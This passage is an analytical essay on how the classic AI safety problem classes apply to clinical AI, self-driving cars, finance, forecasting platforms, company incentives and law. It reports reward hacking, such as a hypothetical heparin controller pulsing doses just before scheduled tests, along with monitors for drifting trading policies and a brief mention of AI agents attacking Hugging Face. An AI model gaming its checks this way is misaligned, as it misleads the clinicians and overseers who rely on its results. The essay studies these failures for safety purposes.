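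The Epic sepsis model shows how the two schemes can complement each other. Raji and colleagues classify it as an engineering failure because its testing before release may have been insufficient. A diagnosis of reward hacking or distributional shift would explain why the model's predictions were poor, and insufficient testing would help explain how it still reached hundreds of hospitals.

An official report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), reproduces the scheme and warns that some functionality problems appear only in real use, so tests of a model can miss them.

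The work of Raji and colleagues is a limited guide to organisational causes because it concentrated on how the product itself was connected to each failure and set aside problems in the surrounding infrastructure and environment. An analyst who wants to know why nobody reviewed Uber's videos still needs a method like STPA.

They also argued in 2022 that fears of AI systems too intelligent to control were "extremely premature", because so many products didn't work. The attack on Hugging Face four years later is hard to reconcile with that view, because the agents did harm by being skilled. An analyst should still ask early on whether a product could do its job, because a better reward function may not help if it couldn't. If the product could do its job, its competence may be part of the danger.

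## Adapting the classes to medicine, driving and finance

People in medicine, driving and finance have rewritten the general classes to cover the specifics of their own work. For example, a hospital safety officer deciding whether to approve an AI tool has to ask about scanners, drug doses and tired staff, none of which appear in the five problems.

### Eleven issues in clinical AI

Challen, Denny and colleagues wrote *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) for clinical safety staff and developers of medical AI. They added six issues to the five problems and sorted all eleven by when they expected each to matter in medicine.

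| When | Issue | What goes wrong | Closest of the five problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short term | Distributional shift | Patients or equipment differ from those in the training data | The same |
| Short term | Insensitivity to impact | The system treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad | Reward hacking, since accuracy is a poor proxy |
| Short term | Black box decision-making | Nobody can inspect the reasons for a prediction | None (it belongs under assurance) |
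| Short term | Unsafe failure mode | The system makes a prediction with too little information | Distributional shift, in part |
| Medium term | Automation complacency | A busy clinician trusts the system too much | Scalable oversight, in part |
| Medium term | Reinforcement of outmoded practice | The system keeps recommending what doctors used to do | Distributional shift |
| Medium term | Self-fulfilling prediction | A prediction changes the treatment and so comes true | Reward hacking, through a reward that feeds on itself |
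| Long term | Negative side effects | The system ignores the wider context of its task | The same |
| Long term | Reward hacking | The system earns its reward without reaching the goal | The same |
| Long term | Unsafe exploration | The system tests dangerous new strategies | The same |
| Long term | Unscalable oversight | Monitoring takes too much time | Scalable oversight, with a changed meaning |

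Distributional shift comes first because most research on medical AI in 2019 concerned diagnosis. Developers trained diagnostic systems on labelled examples and clinicians acted on the output, so the systems couldn't experiment on patients but could easily be used on patients unlike those in the training examples. Challen and colleagues mention a system for reading eye scans that worked on images from one scanner but not another. *Safety challenges of AI in medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one retinal model's error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.6% on images from another manufacturer's device.

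Another, less reliable example is the story of the US army's tank detector. Challen and colleagues report it as fact, but Taylor and colleagues tell it as a parable, with different photographs.

Insensitivity to impact is a new name for a familiar problem, a wrong objective. Suppose that missing a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, does 50 times as much harm as removing a harmless mole. If a mole has probability p of being cancer, removing it is better when 50p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 2%. A system that maximises accuracy calls the mole cancer only when p is above 50%. Even a perfect learner would do this, because the objective counts both errors equally. Dermatologists in one comparison leaned towards diagnosing cancer in doubtful cases, which lowered their measured accuracy but made them safer.

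Self-fulfilling prediction is harder to detect because the system appears accurate. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain cancer survive when given treatment meant to cure them, and 5% survive when given only symptom relief. If a pessimistic prediction leads doctors to give 60 of 100 patients only symptom relief, about 19 of the 100 survive. A system retrained on these records will predict 19% survival, which may lead more doctors to give up on a cure. Hospitals can detect this by comparing outcomes for similar patients who received different treatments.

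Challen and colleagues also turned their list into questions that safety staff can ask, such as whether the system has been tested in different places and populations, whether the training labels record a real outcome or a clinician's opinion, and whether the system estimates its own confidence. The question about labels would have exposed the weakness of the Epic sepsis model, which was trained on when clinicians acted. But the questions cover only short-term and medium-term issues, so they leave out four of the five problems.

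### The heparin example

For those four problems, Challen and colleagues imagine a system that controls a patient's heparin and keeps learning while in use. Heparin slows blood clotting, so too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots to form. Staff check the dose with a blood test called the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), which measures how many seconds the blood takes to clot. *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*, a study of heparin dosing, gives the usual target as 60 to 100 seconds and says tests are usually four to six hours apart. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an earlier system that earned a high reward when the aPTT was in that range.

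**Reward hacking.** The system might give a pulse of heparin just before each test. *Updates in Anticoagulation Therapy Monitoring* gives heparin's half-life as 30 minutes during a continuous infusion, so a pulse would wear off quickly. Suppose a patient's aPTT is 30 seconds without heparin, a pulse raises it at once to 90, and the increase halves every 30 minutes. Half an hour later, the aPTT is down to 60 and about to fall below the target range. With one pulse before each six-hourly test, every result is in range, but the patient is in range only about 8% of the time. Real clotting responds less neatly, but the test results would still overstate how much of the time the patient is in range.

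Challen and colleagues also call this "wireheading", but the term doesn't fit, because the system exploits a predictable testing schedule without interfering with the laboratory or its results. *Pharmacology of anticoagulants used in the treatment of venous thromboembolism* recommends testing every six hours at first. Testing at random times would remove the system's advantage, and an independent measure would also help. For example, *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* trained a system to keep patients on warfarin, another anti-clotting drug, within a target range, then also examined strokes, other clots and major bleeds among 5,730 patients from a separate trial.

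**Side effects.** Managing the infusion closely enough to keep the aPTT in range may delay the patient's other medicines, which the reward does not include.

**Unsafe exploration.** The system might try a very large dose to see whether it brings the aPTT into range faster. A designer can cap the dose, but Challen and colleagues leave open how to decide which smaller changes are safe to try.

**Unscalable oversight.** When the system develops strategies for new groups of patients, it may need expensive and inconveniently frequent tests. Testing more often is the obvious way to prevent the pulses, but it would make this problem worse, since testing every half hour would take 48 blood samples a day instead of four.

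Their other example of poor oversight is an insulin pump that makes patients report everything they eat. This burdens patients with supplying information, whereas the 2016 problem concerns checking whether the system did well. An analyst who files both under "oversight" will confuse an inconvenient product with one that is impractical to evaluate.

### Whether the long term has arrived

In 2019 Challen and colleagues called the four long-term issues "merely theoretical in medicine". By 2026 that was only partly true.

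*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and Yan, 2024) describes Oralytics, a trial for people at risk of dental disease that began in spring 2023. Its algorithm learns while it decides how to encourage each participant. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) identifies the method as a form of Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with roughly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. The algorithm therefore explores on real people by continuing to try doubtful options, but a badly chosen message about oral care does little harm compared with a bad dose of heparin. Trella and colleagues also propose planning before launch and monitoring in real time, so the trial also raises the problem of oversight.

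Evidence of side effects comes mostly from old records. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a 2026 study of herbal treatment for a bowel disease, estimated the reward that different dosing policies would earn. Always giving intensive treatment scored highest, at 0.864, because the reward ignored the burden on patients. A policy that took the burden into account scored 0.552. The study identified the omission from these estimates, before it led to any patient receiving unnecessary medicine.

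Reward hacking may have appeared earlier than forecast. If the provisional diagnosis of the Epic sepsis model is right, hospitals were already using a system with the wrong objective in 2018, although it did not act autonomously or learn continually.

The forecast remains most accurate for systems that control drug doses. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, still describes reinforcement learning for dosing as a promising aid to clinicians that needs testing on new patients before deployment. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, another 2026 review, describes automatic control of chemotherapy doses in simulated patients.

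Challen and colleagues were therefore right that autonomous dosing was far off, but they linked the problem of wrong objectives too closely to autonomy. Instead of using the time bands, a safety officer should ask whether the system keeps learning, whether it acts without approval, and what its objective leaves out. The last question applies to every system on the list.

### Adding penalties to the AI Clinician

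The AI Clinician is a research system that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) for patients with sepsis. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, divided into four-hour blocks, without experimenting on any patient. Its reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission.

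*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examined the system using AMLAS, a safety engineering method that links each hazard in the hospital to a requirement the model must meet. The review found that the system had no fixed rule to stop it from recommending obviously dangerous treatment, according to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). Clinicians then defined four hazards, each an extreme underdose or overdose.

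| Hazard | Decision points at risk | Dangerous decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with average blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor, with average blood pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| No fluid, with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid, with normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

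Festor and colleagues retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for every decision that met one of these definitions. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 dangerous decisions, the original system recommended 20,079, and the retrained system recommended 18,929. (The clinicians' counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more than their total, perhaps because some decisions met two definitions.) The retrained system's total was 12% lower than the clinicians'. The original system already accounted for more than half of that difference, and retraining with the penalties reduced its total by about 6%.

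The review had also found a missing rule, but the remedy was a penalty, which only discourages dangerous doses, and 18,929 such recommendations remained. A filter could block all of them, but it would also block some good decisions, since doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after a brain haemorrhage. The high rates in the table suggest that other "dangerous" decisions were deliberate too. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some dying patients probably remained in the data.

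The original reward may not have been wrong, since a perfect learner rewarded for survival would avoid doses that kill. The dangerous recommendations may have come from too few examples, or from records that left out the doctors' reasons. In that case, the penalties supplied medical knowledge that the data lacked. They also corrected the objective for doses that damage organs without causing death.

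Festor and colleagues conclude that safety improved without substantially reducing performance. The estimated value of the system's decisions fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians, and part of that fall reflects the added penalties. But these values are estimated from records of treatment that clinicians chose, so they don't show that any patient would have done better with the system.

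### Automation complacency

A recommendation system can also fail because of how people use it. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice and no longer looking for evidence against it. Automation complacency is the related tendency to miss a system's errors. Challen and colleagues report that complacency is worst when the system has usually been reliable, the clinician is handling several tasks at once, and the shift is nearly over. Unlike most failures on their list, complacency can get worse as the model gets better, as with the Tesla driver who stopped watching the road.

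In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, all written by the researchers. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting doctors who asked for a senior opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. The abstract gives only the 92%, as the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice.

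These results are encouraging, but the experiment lacked the conditions that produce complacency. The doctors had no time pressure, they knew nobody had tested the system on new patients, and a third of its advice was extreme enough to notice. A hospital could learn more by planting a few subtle errors in an otherwise reliable system during ordinary shifts, with someone ready to intercept them.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used harder cases. They gave 228 American critical care physicians imperfect advice on six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have scored by always following the advice. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time. Vaguer advice therefore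 doesn't necessarily fix over-reliance, perhaps because a clear recommendation gives a doctor something definite to disagree with.

### Driving and the spread of errors

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) borrowed its title from the 2016 paper but organised the problem differently. A self-driving car's software is usually a chain of components, in which one identifies objects, another predicts their movement and a third plans the route. An error early in the chain affects everything after it. If three components are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time.

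Their remedy is for each component to pass on its uncertainty as well as its best guess. Suppose the camera software is 80% sure that an object is a plastic bag and 20% sure that it is a child. If it reports only "bag", the planner drives on, whereas a planner that receives both figures can slow down. McAllister and colleagues proposed doing this with Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods in which a neural network estimates the uncertainty of its output. Uber's software in Tempe kept switching between labels for the same pedestrian, and a planner that treated this as a warning might have braked earlier.

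*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) has three themes: safety, interpretability and compliance. The last two reflect a concern that the 2016 list did not need to cover, that passengers must feel safe enough to use the car. Later work has kept the paper's focus on components. The survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) names mistakes by lower-level components as a main cause of crashes in cars controlled by deep learning. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) cites the 2017 paper alongside early work on uncertainty in neural networks, and it too concentrates on perception, the first component in the chain.

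### Finance and the review of reward functions

Banks already have staff who approve models and set risk limits. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) propose that these staff also approve reward functions. They argue that a reward function expresses what the institution wants, so it should get the same review, approval and version control as any other risk policy. Their idea of reward hacking comes from Amodei and colleagues, and the result that most proxies are hackable comes from Skalse and colleagues.

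Their clearest example is fraud detection, where the "reward function" is the cost the bank assigns to each kind of mistake. If approving a fraudulent payment costs c_FN and declining a legitimate one costs c_FP, the system should decline a payment when its probability of fraud exceeds

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

With costs of 1 for a missed fraud and 0.1 for a wrongful refusal, the system declines any payment with a fraud probability above 9%. If a wrongful refusal actually costs 0.5, because the customer leaves for another bank, the threshold should be 33%, and the system should approve a payment with a 20% chance of fraud that it now declines. Banks tend to underestimate the cost of wrongful refusals because fraud appears directly in their accounts and lost customers don't. This is the same fault as insensitivity to impact in medicine, although here the neglected error is the false alarm.

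Aldridge and Krawciw call an unreviewed set of costs "reward hacking, restated for fraud". Under the definitions of the five problems, it is usually better classed as a side effects problem, because the system does stop fraud and the harm falls on customers whom the objective undervalues. The review they propose suits this classification. People outside the model team would approve the costs, test whether wrongful refusals affect legally protected groups more, and record every change.

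They also propose monitoring each system after approval, because a system that keeps retraining may stop behaving as it did when staff approved it. In a simulation, they made a trading policy six times as sensitive to costs without letting it break its position limit. A monitor that could re-run the policy on altered inputs raised an alarm after 7 periods, while one with access only to costs and decisions took 55. Because the researchers programmed this change, the test shows that the monitors can detect it, but not how often real trading systems change this way.

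The evidence that firms need such reviews varies in quality. The finding that 88% of finance professionals report no working governance framework for AI agents comes from a LinkedIn poll of self-selected respondents. Regulatory filings are better evidence. Of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.

### What each profession changed

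| 2016 class | Medicine (Challen and colleagues) | Driving (McAllister and colleagues) | Finance (Aldridge and Krawciw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Kept, but postponed | Not a theme | Included in "reward hacking" |
| Reward hacking | Kept, but postponed | Not a theme | Kept, and made a subject for review |
| Scalable oversight | Renamed, and widened to any burdensome monitoring | Interpretability, in part | Automatic monitors and emergency stops |
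| Safe exploration | Renamed "unsafe exploration" and postponed | Not a theme | No separate entry |
| Distributional shift | Kept and put first | Uncertainty passed between components | Partly replaced by "policy drift" |
| Main additions | Complacency, self-fulfilling prediction, unsafe failure | Passengers' trust | Suppliers' components, and many firms making the same trade |

Medicine, driving and finance add classes mostly to cover other people and firms that affect a system or depend on it. Doctors act on medical predictions, passengers have to trust a car, and a fund can lose money because its competitors run similar models. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 list, concerns one system and its designer, so it helps little with these problems. Which classes a field leaves out depends more on its technology. A field whose systems don't experiment in use has little need for the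 exploration class, but should add it back when they begin to.

Renaming a class of problem for a new field can hide a difference in cause. Distributional shift means that the world around a system has changed, whereas policy drift in finance means that the system's own decisions have changed, often through retraining. Retraining on new data may therefore correct for distributional shift but cause policy drift.

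Definitions also change as people copy them. Cascella's *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a guide from the malpractice insurer MedPro, repeats much of the medical list but omits the time bands and oversight. Its entry for reward hacking describes a system that meets its objectives "without achieving long-term goals". That wording probably comes from the heparin example, in which pulses give good readings but poor long-term control. The definition would not cover a system that fails at its goal immediately, such as one that copies yesterday's normal result into today's record. A profession that writes its own checklist should therefore keep the general test, whether the score rose without the result people wanted, beside each local example.

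## Applying the classes to forecasting platforms, companies and law

A bank that sets sales targets for its staff faces some of the same problems as an engineer who writes a reward function, because people can also score well in ways that defeat the purpose of the score. Economists and lawyers studied such failures long before 2016, so the five problems are worth using here only if they add something to the older ideas.

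Forecasting platforms make a good first test because their objective is a written formula, as in machine learning. On Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus, people estimate the probability of future events and receive a score once the outcome is known. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examines whether these scores reward what the platforms' operators want.

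### From society's goal to the forecaster's reward

Sempere and Lawsen divide the process into three steps:

1. Society sets up a forecasting system to get accurate probabilities.
2. The platform chooses a formula to stand in for accuracy.
3. Forecasters pursue the reward they actually care about, which may differ from the score.

Each step can go wrong. In the first, accuracy may be the wrong goal. A forecast about an Ebola outbreak can change how people respond, so the most accurate forecast may not be the one that leads to the fewest deaths. In the second, the formula may reward something other than accuracy. For example, if it compares forecasters with one another, a forecaster can gain by misleading the rest. In the third, a forecaster may care more about a prize or a reputation than about the score.

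Sempere and Lawsen compare the first two steps to reward specification, the problem of writing down the right objective. They compare the third to a principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who has different aims or knows things the principal doesn't. They chose the second comparison because a platform offers incentives to people who already have aims, rather than building its forecasters from scratch.

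### Why a good forecaster skips hard questions

Many platforms use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true probability of q and a forecaster enters x. The expected score is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = q(1 − q) + (x − q)².

The second term disappears when x = q, so reporting honestly gives the best expected score. The first term remains even for someone who knows the probability exactly, and it is largest when q is 0.5.

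Suppose a forecaster's average score is 0.09, which equals 0.1 × 0.9. Because q(1 − q) is above 0.09 for every q between 0.1 and 0.9, she should expect any question in that range to make her average worse. At q = 0.3, even a perfect answer has an expected score of 0.21. If she has answered nine questions, this one would raise her average from 0.09 to an expected 0.102. This is the first theorem in the paper.

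The second theorem shows that some forecasts hurt her whatever happens. Since 0.09 is 0.3², any forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 will score worse than 0.09. If she enters 0.4, the best score she can get is 0.16.

The incentive to skip uncertain questions also grows as she skips more of them. If she answers only questions with a true probability of 5%, her average will move towards 0.0475, and to protect it she should then skip everything between 5% and 95%. This is reward hacking even though her forecasts are honest, because her record improves while the platform loses her judgement on the uncertain questions, where its clients probably need it most.

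Some platforms instead use a relative score, which subtracts the other forecasters' scores from a forecaster's own. Averaging these differences still discourages some useful forecasts. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen. Entering 0% improves on the crowd's score by only 0.0025. Good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so this entry would lower a good forecaster's average.

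Adding up the differences removes that problem but rewards copying the crowd's forecast. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.04 and 0.36 (lower is better), an average of 0.20, while someone who copied the crowd's 40% scores 0.16. If it does happen, the copier scores 0.36 against an average of 0.40. Either way, the copier beats the average by 0.04 without knowing anything about the question. Copied forecasts also make the crowd's estimate slower to change, because people who copy rarely return to update their forecasts.

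Any relative score discourages forecasters from sharing evidence, because shared evidence helps their rivals. Nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered. This is consistent with the incentive, but they may also have commented rarely because comments take time to write. A dishonest forecaster could also improve her relative score by opening fake accounts that make bad forecasts.

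### A scoring rule that rewarded false probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by entering what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but Sempere and Lawsen prove that the version used on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell was not. These platforms multiplied the score by the share of the time a question was open during which the forecaster had an active forecast. If a question closed early, they counted only the time until it closed. Someone who forecast for the first two weeks of a year-long question would normally have a share of about 4%, but if the event happened and closed the question at that point, the share became 100%.

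Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question closes after a year with the answer "no". A forecaster enters p for the first two weeks and 0 after that. Her expected score is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

The first weeks count for the full score if the event happens, but for only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets her best expected score by entering 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0346), or about 74%. Entering 74% gives an expected score of 0.026, compared with 0.081 for the honest answer of 10% (lower is better).

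Measuring participation against the full year in both cases fixes this. Both terms are then multiplied by 2/52, so the best p is 10% again. Metaculus already did this in 2021. Its new users were so often surprised to get fewer points from questions that closed early that the platform published an explanation.

Sempere and Lawsen discuss this rule under principal-agent problems because forecasters no longer report what they believe. Under the perfect-learner test used for AI incidents, it is a reward specification problem instead, since someone who cared only about the official score would enter 74%. The principal-agent label better fits another of their examples, in which a leading forecaster's own impatience distorted his forecast. He wrote that a question could resolve as yes soon, but would probably take five years to resolve as no, by which time he wouldn't care about his score.

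It is unclear how much harm the flawed rule did. Forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 started too high, as the theory predicts, but one question is weak evidence. Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during an earlier forecasting programme run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. The other participants voted to keep the rule, so any distortion in that programme after the vote was closer to accepted harm than to an accident.

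### Prizes and bold forecasts

A prize for the top few places can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one participant knew the exact distribution behind every answer. Against 30 others, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not far above the 9.7% expected by chance. When she deliberately distorted two of her forecasts, this rose to 17.3%. This was the best of many settings they tried, so it may slightly overstate the gain. With ten questions, the benefit of distorting one forecast was much smaller.

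A prize rewards unusually high scores, and a forecaster who takes risks gets those more often, even if her average gets worse. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful group took the forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. The honest, highly skilled forecasters reached the top five less often than any other group, including the unskilled one.

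One remedy is a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, so that forecasters gain from a higher expected score. The number of tickets must depend on skill enough to give people a reason to work hard, but not so much that the incentive to gamble returns. Another remedy is to pay each person partly for the group's accuracy, which rewards sharing, but then the organiser can't fix the total prize money in advance.

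### What platforms have changed

Metaculus replaced its old points in November 2023 with two new scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat prior, which gives every possible outcome the same probability. Metaculus intends it mainly for newcomers and people who like to answer every question. The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question, which compensates for some questions being harder than others.

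Both scores are averaged over the life of the question and use logarithms, which penalise confident mistakes heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives 99.9 points as the best possible Baseline score on a yes-or-no question and −897 as the worst. Logarithmic scoring suits a platform meant to produce good forecasts of rare, serious events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters.

The changes don't remove every incentive that Sempere and Lawsen described. Someone who always copied the community's forecast would still get a high total Baseline score, although Metaculus limits this by hiding that forecast for a period. The Peer score still gives people a reason to keep evidence from their rivals. Good Judgment already used a proper rule in 2021 on the in-house platform for its Superforecasters, whom it selects for their strong records. But it chose them partly from the top 2% on Good Judgment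 Open, where the flawed rule helped determine who ranked that highly.

### Bonuses and agency costs in companies

Companies also reward people for measurable results, usually with a cruder formula. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) collects examples. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, paid its typists for each keystroke, and they apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. At Wells Fargo, a large American bank, strong sales incentives led staff to open accounts without customers' knowledge.

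Both are cases of reward hacking, because the score rose without the work the company wanted. In the Wells Fargo case, the label leaves out that the people who opened false accounts knew what they were doing. The false accounts may count as an accident for the bank, because it wanted real sales, but they were fraud against its customers.

Economists have a remedy that the five problems don't mention, which is to make the incentive weaker. An invented example shows why this can help. A worker can put in useful effort u or spend effort f on faking results, and the bonus pays b for each unit of either. Each kind of effort costs the worker half its square, so the worker chooses u = b and f = b. Useful effort is worth 1 per unit to the company, and faking does harm h per unit. The total gain, after the costs of effort, is

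b − hb − b².

The best bonus rate is therefore (1 − h)/2. If the worker couldn't fake results, the best rate would be 1. It falls to 0.5 if faking is possible but harmless (h = 0), and to 0.25 if faking does half as much harm as useful work does good (h = 0.5). When h reaches 1, any bonus does more harm than good. Such results help explain why so many companies pay fixed wages. The same idea applies to AI when developers stop training before a model over-optimises its reward.

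A company can also keep the bonus and check the work. Economists call the cost of delegation an agency cost. It includes what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on assurances, and any remaining loss. If false sales cost a company £100,000 a year and catching them all would cost £150,000, the company should leave some uncaught. Scalable oversight describes the same shortage of checks, but its 2016 definition gives no way to decide how much checking is enough.

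### Loopholes and the law of agency

A loophole lets someone comply with the words of a rule while defeating its purpose, so it is the legal version of reward hacking. Suppose a law requires every firm with 50 or more workers to appoint a safety officer. An owner with 80 workers splits the business into two firms of 40 that share a building. Neither firm is then required to appoint a safety officer, so the 80 workers don't have one.

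To diagnose a loophole, an analyst has to know what the rule was for. This is often harder to find out for a law than for a robot, whose engineer can be asked. Legislators may have voted for the same text for different reasons, so there may be no single intention to compare with the result. Some apparent loopholes are also deliberate. For example, a person who pays into a pension to reduce a tax bill is usually doing what the legislature hoped for.

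Courts can also interpret a rule by its purpose, a safeguard that a reward function lacks. For example, many countries have general rules against tax avoidance, which let courts disregard arrangements made mainly to obtain a tax advantage. These rules close loopholes that nobody listed in advance, but they make the law less predictable for people trying to obey it.

The law of agency deals with omissions in a similar way. It applies when one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal), as an employee does when buying supplies for a company. The agent must be loyal to the principal and stay within the authority the principal gave. If the employee takes a secret payment from a supplier, the company has a claim even if the contract never mentioned such payments. A general duty of loyalty therefore covers many gaps that would cause side effects or reward hacking in a program.

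The duty of loyalty works because people broadly understand what loyalty requires and can lose money or a job for breaching it. An AI agent may understand an instruction to be loyal, but it has no savings to pay damages with. The law therefore has to penalise the people and companies that build or use it.

### Value alignment as a principal-agent problem

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reverses the comparison and uses the principal-agent problem to analyse AI. He argues that misalignment can arise on three axes:

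- The objectives axis concerns how well the formal objective captures what the principal wants. It covers reward hacking and side effects.
- The information axis concerns what people can observe and verify about the system. It covers weak oversight and distributional shift.
- The principals axis concerns whose interests count, including developers, users and people whom the system affects.

None of the five problems covers the third axis. A predictive policing system may do what the police want and still harm a neighbourhood that had no say in its design. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, and that institutions have to keep deciding what counts as aligned enough and for whom.

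The argument is strong where people want different things, since better engineering can't resolve the disagreement. It is weaker for the Uber software that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, because nobody wanted that result and engineers could correct it.

Economists' work on information is more useful for diagnosis. LaCroix describes three ways a principal can lack information. In moral hazard, the principal can't observe what the agent does. In adverse selection, the principal can't judge the agent's abilities or character before hiring. In non-verifiability, both can see what happened but can't prove it to a court or regulator. The scalable oversight class mainly covers moral hazard. A company that buys an AI system without being able to test it faces adverse selection, and more monitoring after the purchase may come too late.

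LaCroix also argues that an employee arrives with aims of their own, while an AI system has only the objective that someone programmed. This view is too simple for systems that learn. The agent that ran past a coin to the end of a game level had a correct objective and still learned to pursue something else.

### A general theory of proxy failure

John and colleagues argue that failures in companies, brains and animal populations share one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. A regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. Pressure to make the proxy less accurate arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and can be raised in ways that don't serve the goal.

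Their main example comes from Hanoi in 1902, when French officials offered one cent for each rat's tail. Killing rats produced tails and served the goal of reducing the rat population. But people apparently also cut off tails and let the rats go, and some bred rats for their tails. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their rats and the population surged.

Regulators use proxies despite this danger because they can't observe most goals directly, can't predict every consequence, and need a single scale to choose between options. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of scientific journals, which want to publish results that other researchers can repeat but have to decide what to publish before anyone has tried.

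A proxy can fail without anyone cheating deliberately. John and colleagues treat dopamine, a chemical signal in the brain, as a proxy for how valuable an action is. Many addictive drugs affect this signal directly, so the brain overvalues taking them. In some birds, females are thought to prefer redder males because the red pigment indicates good health, but some males have evolved feathers that look more colourful without extra pigment.

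Pressure towards failure doesn't always produce it. A company whose targets drift too far from profit may go bankrupt, and a peacock with too large a tail may not survive. John and colleagues suggest that failures last longest in institutions whose survival isn't threatened in this way. They also expect more complex systems to fail more often, but acknowledge that researchers have yet to test this rigorously.

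#### Objections from other fields

The journal published 20 commentaries with the article. Nonacs objected that two of the biological examples weren't failures. The first was newborn marsupials' race to reach their mother's teats, which John and colleagues see as a proxy for health that newborns with strong forearms can exploit. In one study, 18 newborn opossums competed for 13 teats. The second was the peacock's tail. If peahens prefer long tails, a mother gains by having attractive sons, so the tail may be part of the goal.

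John and colleagues replied that one must choose a regulator, a goal and an agent before calling something a proxy failure, and that there is no single correct choice. Pernu similarly argued that addiction counts as a success if one considers only the dopamine system. He wanted to replace talk of goals with control engineering terms, while Bartlett thought the theory gave too little weight to goal-directed behaviour in evolution.

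The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a critic's counterexample may no longer apply if someone chooses a different goal. Anyone investigating a company or an AI system can avoid this problem by recording the intended goal before looking at the outcome. The mathematical work on hackable rewards supports part of the theory more firmly than the biological examples do.

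Another commentator, Watve, described how two groups can benefit from corrupting the same proxy. Journals and the researchers who publish in them both want the journals to have a high impact factor, a measure based on citations. Neither group has much reason to expose the other. The five problems don't cover this arrangement.

### Human values in unfamiliar conditions

All these comparisons assume that people know what they want. Wei Dai, who wrote four of the seven posts listed in AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety*, questioned that assumption in 2018. He suggested that human values may suffer from distributional shift. People formed their values in a limited range of situations, and their judgements may become almost random outside it. A helpful AI system could accidentally cause this by giving people power faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or by producing persuasive but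 wrong arguments.

Biologists study a similar problem called evolutionary mismatch. Gaining weight easily helped people whose food supply was uncertain, but it harms many people who can buy food at any time.

One researcher replied to Dai that people can reason explicitly about strange situations and notice when their intuitions are unreliable. Human reasoning has also worked in environments very different from the ones it evolved in. Dai answered that reasoning can fail too, and that it may make the same errors as intuition, as when people argue themselves into what they already wanted to believe. He gave cults and conspiracy theories as examples.

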